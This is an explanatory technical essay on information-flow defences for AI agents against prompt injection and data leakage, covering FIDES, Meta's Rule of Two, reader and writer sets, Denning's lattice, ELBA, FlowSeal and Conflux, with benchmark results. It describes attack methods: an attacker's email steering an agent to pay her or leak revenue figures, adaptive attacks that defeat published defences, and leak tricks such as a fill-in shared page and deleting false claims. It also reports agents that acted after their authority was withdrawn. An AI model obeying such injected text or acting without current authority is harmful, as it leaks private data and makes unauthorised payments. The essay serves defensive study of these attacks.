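With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues reviewed them by hand and concluded that none was a real breach. They discounted such cases when, for example, the software had blocked the attack or the attack had changed only the text of an answer.

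The basic planner was therefore as secure as FIDES once the checks were on, but FIDES can complete more tasks under the same checks. The next table shows the percentage of tasks each planner completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack. The last row is a simple average of the four settings.

| Setting | Basic, checks off | Basic, checks on | FIDES, checks off | FIDES, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
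| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 50.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 65.0 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 63.8 | 47.6 |
| Average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 60.6 | 50.0 |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed about eight percentage points more tasks than the basic planner under enforcement (50.0% versus 41.9%). Travel tasks were the exception because many travel tools may run in an untrusted conversation as long as they disclose nothing confidential. The checks therefore hardly affected the basic planner there, while FIDES still had to manage variables.

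With o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, the advantage under enforcement grew to 16%. The variables also hurt performance less with the stronger model. With the checks off, FIDES trailed the basic planner by 23.7 points using GPT-4o but only 6.3 using o1. Both models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

The 6.3% loss comes from the variables alone, with no policy in force. A company deciding whether to adopt FIDES would instead want to compare an unprotected agent with a protected one, and for GPT-4o that means a drop from 84.3 to 50.0.

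A better model can recover only part of that loss. Costa and colleagues found that the policy had worked as intended in most of GPT-4o's failures. For instance, many banking tasks require the agent to open a file and do what it says, but opening the file makes the conversation untrusted. They judged that the right actions depend on what the agent reads in about 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, compared with 5% of the office tasks. Typed answers might help with some of these, but the version they tested didn't include constrained decoding, so the benchmark doesn't show how much.

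The labels in this test were also better than a company could expect. To get a clear baseline, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so no attack came through a field marked as trusted. A company would have to work out for itself which fields attackers might write to.

Even with correct labels, the policy doesn't check whether a decision is sensible. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if there had been a suspicious transaction. The planner could see the trusted amounts and dates, but the subject line was hidden. It decided that a large payment looked suspicious and changed the password without opening the subject line. The policy allowed this, and the benchmark counted the task as complete.

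Token use varies a good deal with the design. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes agents that operate a computer through its screen. A version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many tokens as an undefended agent because it sent the planner the whole history again at every step. A version based on CaMeL, a related system that calls its planner only once, used 1.88 times as many as the undefended agent.

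*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) compares the attacks that still counted as successes against four systems of this kind, including FIDES, and finds that they are mostly the same few cases. In one, the agent quotes hotel reviews word for word, including text written by an attacker. This causes no improper tool call, so there is nothing for the policy to block. The paper takes the overlap as a sign that these cases mark a limit of the whole approach rather than a flaw in any one design.

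### Attackers who adapt to the defence

AgentDojo's attacks are a fixed set, and testing against fixed sets has led researchers to overestimate defences before. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, summarises a study in which 14 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences and kept revising their attacks until they succeeded. Attack success had been near zero in the original evaluations of most of the defences, but the revised attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The defences relied on rewording prompts, training the model or filtering its input.

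Narisetty and colleagues argue that defences outside the model, including FIDES, had earned their reputation with only scattered tests against attackers who adapt. They tested one of these defences, Progent, which checks each tool call against rules about tool names and arguments. A language model writes these rules and can widen them during a task. The researchers attacked this process by presenting the malicious action as routine and already approved.

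Their agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and each figure is an average over three runs in AgentDojo's banking, Slack and office settings.

| Condition | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, standard attack | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adapted attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

The adapted attack did slightly worse than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its politer wording made the agent less likely to obey, so the low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. No attack succeeded in the office setting even without Progent, so the comparison rests on two settings with eight user tasks each. The defended runs needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. The study has not been peer reviewed, and LaunchSafe, the company behind it, builds security tools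 on the principle the study tested.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a larger test with similar results, ran adaptive attacks against ten defences and five models, and found that fixed attacks often made defences look much better than they were. PIGuard, a program that tries to recognise injections, stopped every fixed attack on a GPT-4o mini agent but let through 28.0% of the adapted ones. Five defences, including PIGuard and Progent, kept the success rate of fixed attacks on that agent close to zero, but only Progent did so against adapted attacks. Attacks succeeded far more often when the user named no action and told the agent to do whatever a document said. A two-label policy tends to block such requests outright.

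But checks outside the model don't help in every setting. *INFUSE*, a benchmark published in October 2026, tests Progent and a CaMeL-style policy, both adapted to agents that type commands into a shell. Across five models, neither produced a statistically significant reduction in successful attacks. *INFUSE* limits this conclusion to its own adaptations. One possible explanation is that a shell is a single tool that can do almost anything, which makes it much harder to restrict with rules about tool calls than a tool that only pays invoices.

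None of these studies attacked FIDES or a plain two-label policy. Such a policy would plausibly resist attacks better than a detector, because once the conversation is untrusted, no wording can get a consequential call past the check. Mallory would have to get her text labelled as trusted, persuade a person to approve the action, or do damage with tools that the company hasn't classed as consequential. All three seem possible in a real company, and AgentDojo's fixed attacks are weak evidence of how often they would work.

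### The Rule of Two

A company can apply much the same thinking without tracking labels by checking an agent's capabilities before it runs. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can then write an instruction that makes the agent fetch private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents this theft. Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, since an attacker can keep trying until one succeeds.

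Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends this to harms other than theft. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it changes state or communicates externally

An agent that needs all three should run only under supervision, such as a person approving its actions. A session here means one context window, so starting a new one resets the count.

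Meta's example is an email assistant that receives a message with instructions to forward the user's inbox to an attacker. The developer can remove [A] by letting the assistant read only mail from trustworthy senders, or remove [B] by running it in an environment without sensitive data. The developer can also restrict [C] by letting the assistant write only to trusted recipients or by having a person check each draft.

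Willison liked the rule but objected that Meta's original diagram marked every pair of properties as "safe". He pointed out that an agent with untrusted inputs and the power to change things can do harm without seeing private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] covers any system that matters, so an agent without it can change only things of no consequence, for example in a sandbox. Meta then changed "safe" to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reading answers the objection but makes [B] very broad, since a payment system counts as sensitive even if the agent can't read any records.

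The rule is cruder than labels but easier to use. A developer can apply it on paper to an agent built by someone else, whereas labels require changes to the software. However, the rule is based on what the agent might read during the session, while a label records what it has read so far. Alice and Bob's shared agent reads incoming mail, can look up revenue and can pay invoices, so it has all three properties and the rule requires supervision throughout. With labels, it could pay invoices unsupervised until it opened the first email.

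### Who counts as trusted, and for what

Both approaches require someone to list what is trusted. In f-secure, anything from the system's users or its own tools counts as trusted, as does any outside source those users choose to trust. Meta suggests filtering a coding agent's data by author, which requires a record of authors and a decision about which ones to trust.

The list can be wrong even when everyone on it is honest. If Alice pastes a paragraph from Mallory's email into her request, the software labels the message trusted because it came from Alice. Narisetty and colleagues think everything else depends on how these first labels are assigned, and they found this step under-specified in every system they surveyed.

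The other difficulty is that one label has to cover every action. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent acts, but a trusted label doesn't record that. Suppose Alice asks the shared agent to work through some notes from Bob, an engineer who is allowed to merge code but not to pay invoices. One note tells the agent to pay an invoice, and another tells it to merge some code. If the company labels Bob's notes as trusted, the agent can pay the invoice. If the company labels them as untrusted, the software refuses the merge as well as the payment.

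## Reader sets and writer sets

A label can hold a list of names instead of a single T or U. Costa and colleagues define two such lists, a reader set of the people allowed to see a piece of data and a writer set of the people who may have contributed to it. Like T and U, both carry over to whatever the agent derives from the data.

### How the sets combine

Suppose A, B and C may read document x, while B, C and D may read document y. If an agent combines x and y into one text, only B and C may read the result:

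{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

A may not read y, and the combined text could reveal y to her. D is in the same position with x.

Writer sets combine by union. If A, B and C can write to x, and B, C and D can write to y, then any of the four may have contributed to the combined text:

{A, B, C} ∪ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C, D}

As an agent reads more sources, its reader set can only shrink or stay the same. Its writer set can only grow or stay the same, because reading another source never removes the influence of the people who wrote the earlier ones.

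Suppose only Alice can read or enter the small company's revenue figures. She and Bob can both read and write to a planning thread, and both can read the company's incoming mail.

| Item | Readers | Writers |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue figures | Alice | Alice |
| Planning thread | Alice, Bob | Alice, Bob |
| Mallory's email | Alice, Bob, Mallory | Mallory |
| Summary of the figures and the thread | Alice | Alice, Bob |
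| Summary of all three | Alice | Alice, Bob, Mallory |

Bob helped write the thread, but he is not allowed to read a summary that mixes it with the revenue figures. Mallory may have influenced the last summary without being allowed to see it.

### Who may receive a message

Reader sets lead directly to a disclosure policy. Let S be the reader set of the information in a message, and R the set of people who can read the channel, such as an email's recipients or the members of a group chat. The software sends the message only if everyone on the channel is in the reader set:

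R ⊆ S

If Alice asks the agent to post the first summary in the team channel, R is {Alice, Bob} and S is {Alice}, so the software blocks the post. It would send the same summary to Alice in a private message.

A shared agent's ordinary replies need this check too. Costa and colleagues treat answers to the user as inconsequential and check policies only before tool calls, which is reasonable if the agent's only user may read everything it fetches. But when a shared agent answers Bob, the reply can reveal data he isn't permitted to read. They note that the software can instead run the check as soon as the planner proposes an action, which would include a final answer.

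The policy limits what an injection can leak. If Mallory's email causes the model to try to send her the revenue figures, the software blocks the message because she isn't in the reader set for those figures. But she could still make the agent post a false notice in the team channel, using only text that Bob is allowed to read, or delete a file, which discloses nothing.

### Adding the integrity policy

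The integrity policy is the two-label check on consequential actions. The next table applies each policy to five requests, assuming the company trusts text from employees and counts posting and messaging as consequential.

| Request | Disclosure policy only | Integrity policy only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice asks the agent to post a summary of the thread in the team channel | allowed | allowed | allowed |
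| Alice asks it to post the revenue figures there | refused | allowed | refused |
| Bob asks it to message him the revenue figures | refused | allowed | refused |
| Mallory's email leads it to post a false notice there | allowed | refused | refused |
| Mallory's email leads it to send her the revenue figures | refused | refused | refused |

Costa and colleagues describe the integrity policy, when used on its own, as a form of robust declassification. Declassification means deliberately letting more people see data than its label allows, and it is robust here because an attacker can't trigger it. They assume any disclosure outside the reader set is intentional because it happens in a trusted context.

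That assumption is sensible for Alice's request, since she may well have the authority to share the figures. It fails for Bob's request because he is trusted but has no right to see the figures, and the software would treat his request as a deliberate release of them. A shared agent therefore needs the disclosure policy even if nobody attacks it.

### Named readers and anonymous writers

The FIDES policies use names for readers but only T and U for integrity, so Alice's figures would have the label (T, {Alice}). Costa and colleagues define writer sets but don't use them in these policies. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), a successor to FIDES, makes the same choice. *APPA* (2026) also pairs a set of named readers with a position on a trust scale, such as "suspicious" or "trusted".

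The hybrid is easier to run. Companies already keep lists of readers, as file permissions and email recipients, and the disclosure policy only has to compare two lists. A writer set has no obvious use until the company decides which actions each writer may cause. With T and U, the company only has to decide whose text to trust, which is enough to block the payment to Mallory.

For that one question, the hybrid loses nothing. Let E be the set of people the company trusts, and label data T if its writer set W is contained in E. When the agent combines two pieces of data,

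W₁ ∪ W₂ ⊆ E exactly when W₁ ⊆ E and W₂ ⊆ E

so the software gets the same answer whether it combines the names or the two-valued labels. But T doesn't show whether Alice or Bob wrote something, so a company that wants to accept her text for payments and his for merging code needs the writers' names.

Other systems record names for both readers and writers. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes each label in CaMeL as a pair: one part lists the sources that influenced a value, and the other restricts its readers.

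### Denning's lattice

The theory behind these rules comes from Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). She observed that most access control mechanisms control immediate access to an object but not where the information goes afterwards. In the small company, the access matrix stops Bob from opening the accounts, but it doesn't stop an agent from opening them and posting what it finds in a channel he reads.

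Denning gave each object a security class and wrote A → B when information in class A may flow into class B. The operator ⊕ combines the classes of two inputs to give the class of anything computed from them. She argued that any consistent set of such rules must form a lattice, an ordering in which any two classes have a single least restrictive class at or above both.

If a system allowed a program to store a + b in c but not to store a there, a user could set b to zero and get a into c anyway. Each input must therefore be allowed to go wherever the result may go. Conversely, if a and b may each flow to the same place, a program could copy both there and multiply them, so their combination must be allowed there as well. The combined class must therefore be the least restrictive class that is restrictive enough for both inputs, which is the "join" in the two-label model.

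Her simplest lattice has two classes, confidential and unconfidential. A richer one uses sets of properties, such as medical, financial and criminal. Information that combines medical and financial records may flow only into objects marked with both properties. These sets combine by union because each property adds a restriction. Reader sets list permissions instead, so by the same principle they combine by intersection.

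Denning also distinguished explicit flows, in which a program copies information, from implicit ones, in which someone can infer it from what the program did. For example, if b starts at 1 and a program runs "if a = 0 then b := 0", anyone who looks at b afterwards learns whether a was zero, even if the assignment never ran.

Labels on agents mostly address explicit flows. Costa and colleagues prove that their tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy, which rules out unwanted direct flows but not inferences from the agent's choices. If Bob can see a log of tool calls, and the agent looks up revenue and then opens the redundancy policy, he can reasonably guess at the revenue figures. They argue that preventing such inferences would essentially mean barring the agent from any tool with publicly visible effects once it had called one that might read secret data.

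### Labels with owners

Intersection can leave a reader set empty. Myers and Liskov, in *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model* (2000), give the example of a taxpayer who uses a firm's software to prepare a tax form. Only the taxpayer may read his financial data, and only the firm may read the private database that its software consults. The finished form draws on both, so nobody may read it.

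Someone has to release it, and in earlier systems that took a party whom everyone trusted. The decentralised label model, which the two had introduced in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (1997), needs no such party. A label is a list of policies, each with an owner and the readers whom that owner allows:

{o₁: r₁, r₂; o₂: r₂, r₃}

Only r₂ may read this data, because only r₂ appears in both policies. Each owner may relax its own policy but not anyone else's. The firm can remove its policy from the finished form, which lets the taxpayer read it. It can't remove the taxpayer's policy, so it still can't send the form to anyone else.

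A plain reader set doesn't contain enough information to handle a change in one owner's policy. Suppose the owner of x now agrees to let D read it. B, C and D should then be able to read the text that combines x and y, since {A, B, C, D} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C, D}. If the software kept only the earlier result, {B, C}, it would have no record of whose policy had excluded D. Myers and Liskov keep a separate reader set for each owner for this reason.

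In the small company, the finance department could own the policy on the revenue figures and add Bob to it so that he could read the summary. Bob's own agreement would not give him access. The model should not have the power to relax a policy either, because an attacker might manipulate it into doing so. Myers and Liskov suggest limiting this power to the small part of the program that releases the final result.

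They also wanted most checks to happen before a program runs, partly because a failed run-time check can reveal information about the data. This is harder with an agent, because its next step may not be determined until the model has processed the last result.

### Type-checking an agent's programs

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) recovers some of this early checking by having the agent act through short Haskell programs. Haskell's types can restrict what a program does as well as what data it handles. The paper's system, ELBA, rejects a program that fails the type check before any of it runs.

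In one ELBA example, an agent compiles bibliographies and may use only entries from the DBLP database. The function that writes to the file accepts only values of a special type that only the DBLP lookup can produce, so the agent can't write an entry it made up. Across 100 tasks, an ordinary agent with web search got the authors, year or DOI wrong in 19 of 1,002 citations, while the ELBA agent made no such errors in 925.

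Who may see data and which sources influenced it can depend on what a program reads while running, so ELBA uses LIO, an existing Haskell library whose labels record both. LIO keeps a current label for the running program and updates it with every read. In one example, a program fetches a page from phony.com and then tries to write its contents to the user. The fetch adds phony.com to the current label's sources, which makes the label's integrity too low for that write, so LIO stops the program with an error.

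An agent can avoid this loss of rights by having a subagent do the reading. The subagent's label changes as it reads, but its answer comes back as a sealed value, and the outer agent's label stays the same. The outer agent can pass a sealed draft to a messaging tool, which checks the recipient and the contents. Unlike the isolated model in FIDES, an ELBA subagent keeps its tools, because LIO checks each call against what the subagent has read.

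Zhou and colleagues tested ELBA on the Slack part of AgentDojo, which pairs 21 user tasks with 5 injections. Every model resisted all the standard attacks even with the policies off, so the researchers simulated a worst case. Whenever a subagent received text containing an injection, they deleted its real task and left the attacker's text as its only instructions. Each model faced 735 such attempts over seven runs.

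| Model | Injections resisted, policies off | Injections resisted, policies on | Tasks completed, policies off | Tasks completed, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 425 | 735 | 523 | 351 |
| Opus 4.8 | 460 | 735 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT 5.4 | 621 | 735 | 558 | 338 |
| Sonnet 5 | 540 | 735 | 494 | 294 |

LIO enforces the policies deterministically, whatever the model does, so the perfect scores confirm that the policies cover these five injections. They are not really estimates of a success rate. LIO also reduces the number of tasks completed by between 33% and 44%.

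ELBA still completed more tasks than CaMeL. With policies on and no attack, it completed 8 to 10 of the 21 tasks, depending on the model, compared with 4 to 6 for CaMeL. With so few tasks, the difference for at least one model could be chance, but ELBA's lead was clearer in the larger set of runs with standard attacks. ELBA also took about three times as long. AgentDojo has only one user per task, so these results don't show whether the labels would keep Alice's figures from Bob.

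### Leaks without an injection

Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, studied disclosure directly, and left prompt injection out of scope. Their attackers make ordinary-looking requests to a personal assistant that holds someone's private records. In the running example, Jane's agent knows Mark's mental health diagnosis, and his ex-wife Emily wants it. She has three methods:

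- She creates a shared page with a blank section for Jane's notes, so that disclosing the diagnosis looks like joint work.
- She lists true and false claims about Mark and asks the agent to delete the wrong ones. The claims that remain are true.
- She emails a request to reply only "completed", while a shared page tells the agent to write the details there.

The second method is an implicit flow of the kind Denning described, since the agent reveals the diagnosis without writing a word of it.

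The study compared several prompt-based defences with FlowSeal, a system that intercepts outgoing tool calls. One prompt tells the model to follow a fixed procedure for verifying identity and getting consent. The next table shows the percentage of sensitive items that leaked across 105 scenarios, each run three times with DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Attack | Consent procedure in the prompt | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
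| Shared page to fill in | 52.2 | 0.5 |
| Deleting false claims | 75.6 | 2.3 |
| Email plus shared page | 43.8 | 2.2 |

FlowSeal stores each sensitive record with its owner and a list of people authorised to receive it. Code tracks which records the agent has read. Only people authorised to receive both of two records can receive a summary of them, which amounts to intersecting the records' reader sets.

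Labels aren't always enough to decide whether a message can be sent. If the software doesn't already know whether to trust a recipient, a second model compares the outgoing text with the protected records and answers "safe" or "blocked". This model doesn't see the conversation, so Emily can't argue with it, but it can still make mistakes. Shim and colleagues tested the system without it. When the software blocked every message that the model would have judged, 1.3% of items leaked in the shared-page attack, but the agent completed none of its harmless tasks, down from 72.4%. When the software let all those messages through, leakage rose to 24.9%. The agent completed no tasks partly because every recipient in the test was unknown and the owners ignored requests for consent, but the result also shows how restrictive labels become when nothing can relax them.

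The 72.4% also covers only tasks that needed no sensitive information. In a separate test where the owner agreed to share whenever the agent asked, FlowSeal delivered only 32.7% of the records it should have, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for four of the prompt-based defences. Shim and colleagues attribute this to the agent asking for consent less often.

The study did not test FIDES. It claims that FIDES would be vulnerable to these attacks because the model enforces its policies, but in Costa and colleagues' design, code enforces them by comparing the labels before each tool call. If the reader set for Mark's diagnosis excluded Emily, that code should stop an agent that had read the diagnosis from writing to a page she can see. It should also block the deletions, provided the company treats editing a shared page as sending information to everyone who can read it.

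## Requiring permission from everyone who influenced an action

Conflux, the system Buckley and Schroeder de Witt propose, uses the company's existing permissions to determine what each writer may cause an agent to do, because a writer set doesn't include this information. The agent may take an action only if everyone who influenced that action has permission to perform it. This intersection rule needs no separate list of whose text to trust.

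### Influence and privilege escalation

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt say that an action escalates privilege if at least one principal who influenced it lacks permission to perform it when the software carries it out. The definition doesn't depend on malice or prompt injection. If an honest customer's email leads the agent to pay a bill, the payment is an escalation because customers don't have permission to pay the company's bills. A payment made at the request of a dishonest finance employee is not an escalation if she had permission to make it herself.

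People can influence an action by supplying a value for it, such as an account number, or by affecting which tool, recipient or next step the model chooses. Like FIDES, Conflux treats everything in the model's input as an influence on the action, so it counts every recorded author of that input. It also counts the recorded authors of any argument that matters to the permission, such as a payee. If any input has no recorded author, the whole set of authors is unknown.

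Let D be this set of influencing principals, and write P(u, a) when principal u has permission to perform action a. The rule is then:

allow a only if D is known, D ≠ ∅, and P(u, a) holds for every u ∈ D

The rule requires D ≠ ∅ because a statement about every member of an empty set is automatically true. Without this condition, an action with no recorded influences would be allowed without anyone's permission. Ordinary code, rather than the model, applies the rule and determines the result just before the tool runs.

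### The rule in the small company

Since everyone in D needs the permission, the agent may do only what appears in all of their permission lists. The small company's access matrix gives:

Alice and Bob: {pay, post} ∩ {merge, post} = {post}

Alice and Mallory: {pay, post} ∩ ∅ = ∅

| Who influenced the action | Pay invoices | Merge code | Post in the team channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | allowed | refused | allowed |
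| Bob | refused | allowed | allowed |
| Alice and Bob | refused | refused | allowed |
| Alice and Mallory | refused | refused | refused |

The matrix also has a column for reading revenue. It doesn't appear here because the rule covers only actions with effects outside the agent, and Conflux decides reads separately.

A two-label policy had to trust or distrust Bob's notes for every action. Under this rule, the notes can no longer cause a payment, because Bob isn't allowed to pay invoices. But if Alice asked the agent to work through the notes, the rule also blocks the merge, because Alice isn't allowed to merge code. Bob would have to make the request himself for the merge to go through.

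### Adding an influence can only remove options

Let Permitted(X) be the set of actions that everyone in X may perform. If X ⊆ Y, then

Permitted(Y) ⊆ Permitted(X)

Adding someone to the group whose permission is required never allows a new action, because any action that everyone in the larger group may perform is also one that everyone in the smaller group may perform. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt call this property monotonicity. Mallory therefore can't give the agent new options by writing to it. She can take options away, though, so an attacker who only wants to stop the company paying its bills could do that by getting the agent to read one email.

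The intersection rule is also the most permissive sound rule, where "sound" means that it never allows an escalation. If another rule using the same set D and the same permissions allows an action that the intersection rule refuses, then someone in D lacks permission for that action, so the other rule isn't sound. A designer who wants to allow more therefore has to record influences more precisely or define security failure differently.

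### Biba's low-water mark

The rule descends from the low-water-mark policy in Biba's 1977 integrity model, which also lies behind the two-label scheme. In the notation of lecture slides from Purdue University, when program s reads object o, the program's integrity level drops to

min(i(s), i(o))

A program that reads one low-integrity file can therefore lose write access to the files it needs to change for its job, and it doesn't regain that access until someone restarts it.

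Biba proposed three integrity policies. Young notes in *Modeling Integrity*, a university lecture, that only a different one, strict integrity, had much continuing influence. It prevents the problem by forbidding a program to read anything below its own integrity level. That rule would be of little use for an agent whose job includes reading email, which may be why the less influential policy has come back.

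Like ranked message roles, a single scale from low to high can't represent Alice's and Bob's differing permissions. But Biba's levels could also include compartments, and treating each person's set of permitted actions as their level would come close to the intersection rule, because the "minimum" of two such levels is their intersection. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt therefore don't claim to have invented a new lattice. In practice, Conflux differs by keeping people's names and looking up their current permissions. If the company gives Bob permission at noon to pay invoices, a payment that he and Alice influenced can go through that afternoon. Software that had kept only their combined level from the morning would still refuse it.

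### The confinement theorem

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that an agent under the rule never escalates privilege, provided that five assumptions hold:

1. Every action that the rule covers goes through the check, and the software carries it out only if this check and all of Conflux's other checks pass.
2. The record names a principal for every input that influenced the model or the action. This includes anyone who controlled which messages reached the model, and copying a text doesn't remove its earlier authors.
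3. The running software really does apply the intersection rule.
4. Immediately before acting, the software repeats the check against current permissions for the exact action it is about to perform. If permissions change between the check and the action, it cancels.
5. The set of influencing principals is known and contains at least one.

The proof follows a run step by step and shows that the recorded set always includes everyone who has contributed so far. This holds for the initial input. Reading a document adds its authors, who by the second assumption include the authors of whatever it was copied from. A call to the model grants no permissions. When the agent acts, the first and third assumptions ensure that everyone in the recorded set may perform the action, and the fourth ensures that this is the same action and that the permissions are current. Since the recorded set includes everyone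 who influenced the action, they all have permission to perform it.

The proof is short because its conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions. It is mainly useful as a list of what a developer has to get right. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt consider the second assumption, that authorship records are accurate, the most contestable, and such records can go wrong in ordinary ways.

The fourth is easy to overlook. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) studies agents that act on an earlier approval that someone may since have withdrawn. In 18 service tasks, a fact that the agent's authority depended on changed while it worked. Without any signal of the change, all five models tested usually finished the task anyway, without authority for the effect. Timely notices prevented nearly all of these effects for the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, but fewer for Qwen and Gemma. The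 paper proposes that the service carrying out the action check authority in the same indivisible step, as the theorem assumes.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem doesn't cover messages. Conflux treats a message as a disclosure and applies separate checks on who may see it and whether the necessary people consent. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to posting in the team channel, the one action that Alice and Bob have in common. To extend the theorem to messages, a company would have to record who may send which ones, as the small company's matrix already does for that channel.

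Permission to pay invoices is also permission to pay any amount to any account. If a colleague in finance gives Alice the wrong account number, the rule still allows the payment because both of them have permission to pay invoices. Conflux checks individual arguments as well, but only those that a tool's description marks as carrying authority.

Two finance employees who conspire to pay a false invoice also satisfy the rule, because each has the permission. Companies often guard against this by having one person enter a supplier and another approve the payment, which requires a separate rule. The theorem also does not cover delegation, such as Alice letting Bob pay one invoice while she is away. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt specify how such a grant could work, with an expiry date and a limit of one use, but the current software does not allow any delegation.

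The guarantee also says nothing about usefulness, or about leaks through timing, error messages or the agent's choices.

### The order of reading and acting

Because reading can only remove options, an agent can sometimes complete a task by acting before it reads. Suppose Alice describes an invoice, tells the agent to pay it, and asks for a summary of the morning's mail. If the agent reads the mail first, Mallory joins D and the software refuses the payment. The agent can complete both tasks by paying the invoice while D contains only Alice, then reading the mail.

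Buckley and Schroeder de Witt give a harder example with two documents, which also applies to the small company. A manager with full permissions asks the agent to pay the invoice described in Alice's note and merge the code described in Bob's.

| Plan | Payment | Merge |
|---|---|---|
| Read both notes, then act | refused, because Bob may not pay | refused, because Alice may not merge |
| In one conversation, read Alice's note, pay, read Bob's note, merge | allowed | refused, because Alice's note is still in the input |
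| Handle each note in a separate, isolated run | allowed | allowed |

They say that the second plan permits both actions as long as neither needs the other person's data. That doesn't follow from their own definitions if the agent stays in one conversation, because by the time of the merge, D contains the manager, Alice and Bob, and Alice isn't allowed to merge code. Acting between the reads works only if the second read takes place in an isolated branch, an option they mention in the same discussion. The agent would also have to plan both branches before reading either note, or the first note could influence what happens in the second branch.

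If a single action needs both notes, no order or branching helps. For example, if Alice's note gives the payee for a payment and Bob's gives the amount, the agent could make the payment only if both Alice and Bob were allowed to pay invoices.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt use the term "exposure planning" for choosing the order and the branches in advance. They give each plan a score based on how many new principals, sensitive reads, irreversible effects and branches it involves, and look for the lowest-scoring plan that completes the task. So far they have a finite mathematical model, but not a planner that a working agent could use. Their formula also omits a risk of acting early, which is that the supplier may have cancelled the invoice in an email the agent hasn't read yet.

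### Evidence for Conflux

Nobody has yet shown that Conflux protects an agent that takes actions. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt ran it on AgentDojo with small models, but they don't count those runs as evidence that the defence works. The agents only read data, and an agent that attempts no action can't break the permission rule.

Their other evidence comes from simplified models of the system. A program called SLED replaces the language model with an adversary that may propose any well-formed action, and checks every possible run up to a set limit. In five small configurations, with two or three principals and three to six actions, it covered every case and found no violation. The number of possible runs grows quickly, and when they counted runs in 12 generated environments, nine hit the time limit at the first depth they tried. A second program, SLED-V, uses mathematical solvers, but its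 reference model has only one principal, one action and one permission, so it doesn't test the intersection of different principals' permissions.

A more informative test compares three ways of deciding who counts as an influence. It uses 351 symbolic cases, of which 208 are tasks the agent could complete safely and 48 are vulnerable to misuse.

| Who counts as an influence | Average number of principals | Safe tasks completed | Safe tasks refused | Vulnerable cases let through |
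|---|---|---|---|---|
| The requester only | 1.00 | 208 | 0 | 48 of 48 |
| Everyone who could have written the inputs | 8.62 | 173 | 35 | 0 of 48 |
| Those who actually contributed, with verified identities | 3.08 | 208 | 0 | 0 of 48 |

Checking only the requester's permissions repeats the confused deputy's mistake, and it let every vulnerable case through. The middle row shows why basing the writer set on edit rights can be a nuisance. If the whole company may edit a document, everyone in the company is included in D, even if only one person wrote it. The test didn't use a language model, so the refusal rates may not carry over to real offices.

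### When the author is an outsider

Precise records don't help when a web page's author really is a stranger. Once the agent has read the page, D includes the author, who has no permissions in the company, so the intersection is empty. For outsiders, the rule is as strict as the plain two-label policy. Much office work involves acting on what outsiders write, including customers' complaints and suppliers' genuine invoices.

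One experiment gives a rough idea of how much utility an agent could lose. In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the parts of a larger defence separately, using an agent that ran on the Qwen-3.8-27B model. One part blocks unsafe effects that untrusted or secret data could have reached. Used alone, it stopped every attack in a sample of AgentDojo cases, but the benchmark's utility score fell from 76.8% to 13.6%. On AgentDyn, another benchmark, utility fell from 66.7% to zero. Conflux defines influence differently and might do better, but any rule that blocks all further action once an agent has read a stranger's text is likely to have much the same problem.

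A defender of the rule could argue that these refusals are correct because a stranger has no right to make the company pay anything, but this argument is much more persuasive for Mallory than for a supplier whose bill is due. The agent can still read the supplier's email and report its contents to Alice, subject to the separate checks on disclosure, and she can make the payment herself. This may be enough for a research assistant, but if the company bought the agent to process invoices, Alice still has to do most of that work herself.

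The company could instead give outsiders a few permissions, such as opening a support ticket. This follows the rule, but it weakens the claim that existing permissions are enough, because few companies have recorded which actions a stranger's email may trigger. The company would also have to grant these permissions carefully, since an outsider allowed to create calendar events could create a thousand of them.

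Endorsement is another solution. Alice could check the supplier's account number against the company's records and enter it as her own. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt allow endorsement to change who counts as the author of some data, but not to give anyone a new permission. They leave open when software may safely drop a name from the set without a person checking. Until someone answers that question, I expect the rule to suit agents that work mainly with colleagues' documents, and to require frequent human approval for tasks that start with an incoming email.

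### Authority from the approved task

Outsiders are no longer a problem if authority comes from the user's request instead of from every author whose text influenced the action. In PACE, code turns the signed-in user's request into a capability that limits the resource, arguments, budget and duration of the agent's actions. The code uses only this trusted request, so no email can create or widen a capability. If Alice asks the agent to pay invoice 1182, the agent still has authority to pay it after reading Mallory's email, but has no authority to pay Mallory.

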